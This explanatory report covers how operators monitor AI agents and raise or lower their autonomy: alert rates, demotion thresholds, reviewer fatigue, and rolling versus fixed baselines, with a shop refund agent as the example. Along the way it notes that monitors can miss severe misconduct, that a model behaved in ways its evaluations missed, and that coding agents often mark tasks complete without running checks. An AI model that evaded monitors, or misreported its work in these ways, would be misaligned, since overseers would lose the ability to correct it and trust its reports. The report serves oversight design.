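In March 2026, OpenAI published figures from monitoring its internal coding agents. The monitor had raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level.

These figures include only what the monitor flagged, so they can't show how much it missed. If there were no severe alerts, there may have been no severe misconduct, or the monitor may have missed it or rated it as moderate. How reassuring the lack of alerts is depends on the monitor's sensitivity to severe cases. If it catches 90% of them, two or more cases would almost certainly have produced at least one alert. If it catches 20%, there could have been 13 severe cases and still a 5% chance of no alert. If it can't detect a certain kind of misconduct, there could have been any number of such cases.

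This is a real possibility for OpenAI, whose long-running model behaved in ways its evaluations had missed. An operator can check for wrong ratings by having people read a random sample of the moderate alerts. To find missed cases, it also has to read sessions the monitor didn't flag, or plant severe cases in a test environment and count how many the monitor flags. Planting cases is faster when the harm is rare.

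### Who may change the autonomy level

Most proposals let software reduce an agent's autonomy but require a person to increase it. In Weber and Taneja's Digital Apprentice framework, software demotes an agent when the share of its outputs that people correct rises above a limit, or when the requests it receives differ too much from those it has handled before. To return to its old level, the agent must meet the promotion criteria again and a person must reauthorise it. *Making Agents More Consistent*, also by Weber and Taneja, applies the same principle to scripts that replace an agent's reasoning on repeated tasks. The system can withdraw a script's permission to handle some requests at any time without human approval.

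*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) gives a reason for the asymmetry. Too much restriction causes problems, but a person can reverse it by reviewing the blocked action and allowing it. Too little can do irreversible harm, because the data or money has already gone. The paper also argues against software that relaxes its own limits after a violation, since an attacker could learn to trigger the relaxation.

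The argument is sound for most serious harms, but it applies less well to the shop's refunds and address changes. The shop can often correct a wrong refund, while the harm from delaying a correct address change can be permanent if the van leaves before the change is approved. The shop should therefore consider what harm a delay could do in each category before it makes demotion automatic.

In Shajari's paper on assurance-conditioned authorization, a person sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do, and software works out how much of that authority the current evidence supports. The agent's authority can shrink when conditions change and recover when they return to normal. In the main example, a severe market disruption takes a trading agent outside the conditions under which it was tested. The system might respond by lowering the agent's trading limits, requiring a person's approval, or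 allowing it only to make recommendations.

Automatic recovery is reasonable when the cause was external and the operator can verify that it has ended. If a courier goes on strike, the shop could require approval for missing-parcel claims until the strike is over. But if the agent itself has become worse, the Digital Apprentice rule is safer, because a person should find out what went wrong before the agent works alone again.

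Shajari's system also covers actions already in a queue. Each authorisation carries a version number for the agent's authority, which goes up whenever that authority changes. If an order was authorised under version 41 and the agent's authority is now at version 42, the system does not carry out the order until it has been authorised again. Without a rule like this, the shop could demote its agent at noon and still pay 30 refunds that were already in the payment queue.

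**Little evidence supports the thresholds.** Weber and Taneja don't say what correction rate should trigger demotion, and their pilot didn't test demotion. At the highest autonomy level, people step in only for exceptions, so the correction rate may be low because hardly anyone is checking the agent's work. The shop would have to base demotion on random audits instead. Shajari leaves the thresholds to each operator's policy.

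Khan and Kumar (2026), in *Soei*, propose numerical thresholds for coding agents. In the 45 sessions they examined, when an agent edited code and then marked the task complete, a check had run in between only 42% of the time. They suggest requiring at least 95% before agents may run several sessions that build on one another, and automatically reducing an agent's autonomy if a measure crosses its threshold, for example after a model upgrade. The 42% comes from one developer's work with one product, and it counts failed checks as well as passed ones. The data give no evidence that agents become safe to leave unsupervised at 95%.

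### Separate thresholds for demotion and promotion

If the same threshold is used for both demotion and promotion, an agent near it will keep switching levels by chance. *Eureka* (2026) describes this problem in software that switches between two ways of carrying out a task, and solves it with two different thresholds. An agent between the two stays at its current level.

Suppose the shop checks 100 randomly chosen refunds a week, as the agent first proposed them, whether or not they needed approval. Suppose also that the agent's true fault rate stays at 7%. The table compares a single threshold with two separate ones.

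| Rule, in faults per 100 refunds | Changes of level per year if the rate stays at 7% | Chance of demotion in the first week if the rate doubles to 14% |
|---|---|---|
| Demote at 8 or more, promote at 7 or fewer | 25 | 97% |
| Demote at 14 or more, promote at 5 or fewer | 1 | 54% |

With the single threshold, the shop would promote or demote an unchanging agent about every two weeks. With separate thresholds, it would demote that agent needlessly about once in two years. However, it would respond more slowly to real changes, taking nearly two weeks on average to demote an agent whose fault rate had doubled.

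Weber and Taneja base demotion on a rate rather than individual mistakes so that ordinary variation doesn't cause switching. This helps, but a rate based on 100 cases still varies a great deal, as the first row shows. Their requirement for new evidence and a new authorisation probably does more to prevent repeated switching.

The shop shouldn't promote the agent after a single good week, either. An agent with a 7% fault rate has five faults or fewer in 29% of weeks, so meeting the lower threshold should only allow the shop to consider promotion. The shop still needs a full observation window before it promotes the agent.

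Some events should lead to demotion regardless of any threshold. If the agent pays one customer's refund to another, the shop can immediately require approval while it looks for the cause. Shajari similarly accepts that one severe and credible observation may justify intervention, while repeated harmless oddities may not.

### Fast demotion can miss a slow decline

It seems prudent to lower an agent's autonomy quickly and raise it slowly. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) tested one version of this in a simulation in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*. They combined invented measures of trust, stability and risk into a readiness score, which determined which of six levels of authority each simulated agent should have. If the score fell by more than 0.10 in one step, the agent dropped at once to the level its new score supported. To rise one level, it needed three consecutive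 readings clearly above the boundary. The comparison rule was equally slow to lower and raise authority.

The researchers ran both rules on the same 100 simulated histories, each with a decline and a recovery. The table shows the number of steps, out of 20 in the decline phase, at which the agent had more authority than its score supported.

| How the decline arrived | Fast demotion, slow promotion | Slow in both directions |
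|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Over 5 steps | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| Over 10 steps | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| Over 20 steps | 15.9 | 9.9 |

The fast rule was far better when the decline was sudden but far worse when it was gradual. It responded to how quickly the score fell, regardless of how low the score was. When the decline took 10 or 20 steps, no single step was large enough to trigger the rule, so it never demoted any agent.

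Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger based on the level of the score, but they haven't tested it. They chose the thresholds by design instead of calibrating them on data, and their study didn't use a real agent. The failure on gradual declines doesn't depend on those details, though, because it follows from the rule itself. The shop should demote its agent when faults jump suddenly, and also when the fault rate is too high, however slowly it got there.

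### The cost of demoting an agent needlessly

A needless demotion does harm, even though it only brings back the reviewers. Under the second rule in the shop's example, the agent would take about three and a half weeks on average to have a week with five faults or fewer. At two minutes a proposal, reviewers would spend about 24 hours in that time on work that the shop had decided they didn't need to do. Customers would also wait longer for their refunds.

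Reviewers may also do the work badly. When they return to the queue, about 93% of proposals are sound, and after a few false alarms they have good reason to think this demotion is unnecessary too. Like Anthropic's testers, they may become less careful after dozens of routine prompts.

Tired reviewers can then lead the shop to promote an agent that really has got worse. Suppose the agent's fault rate has doubled from 6.5% to 13%, while the share of faults that reviewers catch has halved from 75% to 37.5%. The intervention rate is still 4.9%, so the agent appears to have recovered. When the shop promotes it, the faults reach customers again. The shop can avoid this by repeating its seeded check before relying on any record from the demotion period.

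A smaller demotion is often better. If the faults are all in missing-parcel claims, which make up a fifth of refunds, the shop can require approval only for those. Reviewers would read about eight proposals a day instead of 41. The shop could also lower the ceiling from $50 to $20, or go back to paying only half of the refunds without approval. Shajari's proposal allows this because it treats spending limits, permitted actions and approval requirements as separate parts of an agent's authority.

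When an alarm may mean serious harm, such as deleted customer records, the operator should reduce the agent's autonomy first and investigate afterwards, even if such alarms are usually false.

### When to start a new baseline

The shop shouldn't reset its baseline just because alarms have become frequent. A reset would stop the alarms by treating the new behaviour as normal, whatever caused it. The shop should investigate first, because different causes call for different changes to the agent's autonomy and to the baseline.

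| What the shop finds | Autonomy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Leave as it is | Keep |
| The agent handles the same requests worse | Reduce | Keep, to test whether a repair has worked |
| A new model, instruction or tool | Reduce until there is enough evidence about the new configuration | Start a new one for every measure the change could affect |
| A lasting rise in harder requests | Reduce if the faults now cost too much | Start a new overall one, but keep the rates for each kind of request |
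| A change in how people or software score the work | Leave as it is | Score old cases again by the new standard |

Weber and Taneja also match the response to the cause. If the agent had got worse, they would restore an earlier version and review its work more often. If the expert's method had changed, they would give the agent new examples, and if the scoring had changed, they would recalculate the historical record.

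After a configuration change, the old baseline may no longer apply. Shajari describes three ways to handle an agent's authority until a new baseline is ready. The strictest is to require approval for important actions until there is new evidence. Another is to keep only the parts of the agent's authority that existing evidence still supports. The most permissive is to keep all of its authority, if the earlier tests explicitly covered this sort of change. The shop might choose the first for a new model, the second for a new tool that only changes stock records, and the third for a change in the wording of messages, if it had already tested the agent with several wordings.

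An agent's own learning, for example from notes on past cases, can count as such a change. Shajari would reconsider the evidence when the learning affects something the agent's authority depends on. Otherwise, the agent's baseline could become outdated without any entry in its change log.

The shop should reset the baseline for a workload shift only after confirming that the mix of requests has changed and settled, that the agent still handles old requests as before, and that its fault rate for each kind of request is about the same. A busy December calls for a temporary adjustment rather than a reset, because a baseline made in December would be wrong by February.

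A confirmed shift in the cases an agent handles doesn't mean that the agent should keep its autonomy. If more missing-parcel claims raise the reversal rate from 2% to 3%, the agent is no worse than before, but the shop has 50% more wrong refunds to correct and may want people to approve the harder claims.

### Slow drift and the rolling baseline

AWS recommends updating the baseline regularly. A rolling baseline, which covers only a recent period such as the last four weeks, does this automatically, but it also adapts to a slow decline.

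Suppose the shop's reversal rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. With 200 refunds a week, the weekly number of reversals rises by one every five weeks, which nobody would notice. After 20 weeks the rate has doubled to 4%. The table compares each week's rate with the average of the previous four weeks and with the original 2%, using three-sigma limits for both.

| Week | True rate | Rolling baseline | Chance of an alarm that week, rolling baseline | Chance of an alarm that week, fixed baseline |
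|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 2.75% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 20 | 4.0% | 3.75% | 0.7% | 28% |

The rolling baseline stays a quarter of a percentage point behind the true rate, so every week looks ordinary. Over the 20 weeks, the shop has about a 15% chance of an alarm, roughly the same as if nothing had changed. With the fixed baseline, the chance is about 90%. (These figures leave out the chance variation in the baselines themselves.)

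The remedy is to keep a fixed reference beside the rolling baseline. The rolling baseline helps the shop notice a sudden change from recent weeks, such as one caused by a bad software update, while the fixed reference shows how far the agent has moved in total. The shop can also compare the two directly, using the four-week limit of 28 reversals in 800 refunds. In this example, the four-week average is expected to reach that limit in about week 17, even though no single week stood out from those before it.

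A fixed reference will raise alarms about every lasting change, including harmless ones. Once the shop has investigated such a change and accepted it, it can set a new reference, recording the date, the reason and the name of the person who approved it. It should keep the old one. If the shop routinely replaced the reference every three months, the reference would become a slower rolling baseline, and in this example each new one would start about 1.3 percentage points higher than the last.

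Small increases can also add up across justified resets. Suppose the supplier releases four new models in two years, and the share of refunds that are reversed rises by 0.3 percentage points with each one. The shop may reasonably start a new baseline each time, and each increase is too small to distinguish from chance, but together they raise the rate from 2% to 3.2%. The shop should therefore keep its original limit of 3% when it resets the baseline, unless somebody decides that more wrong refunds are acceptable.
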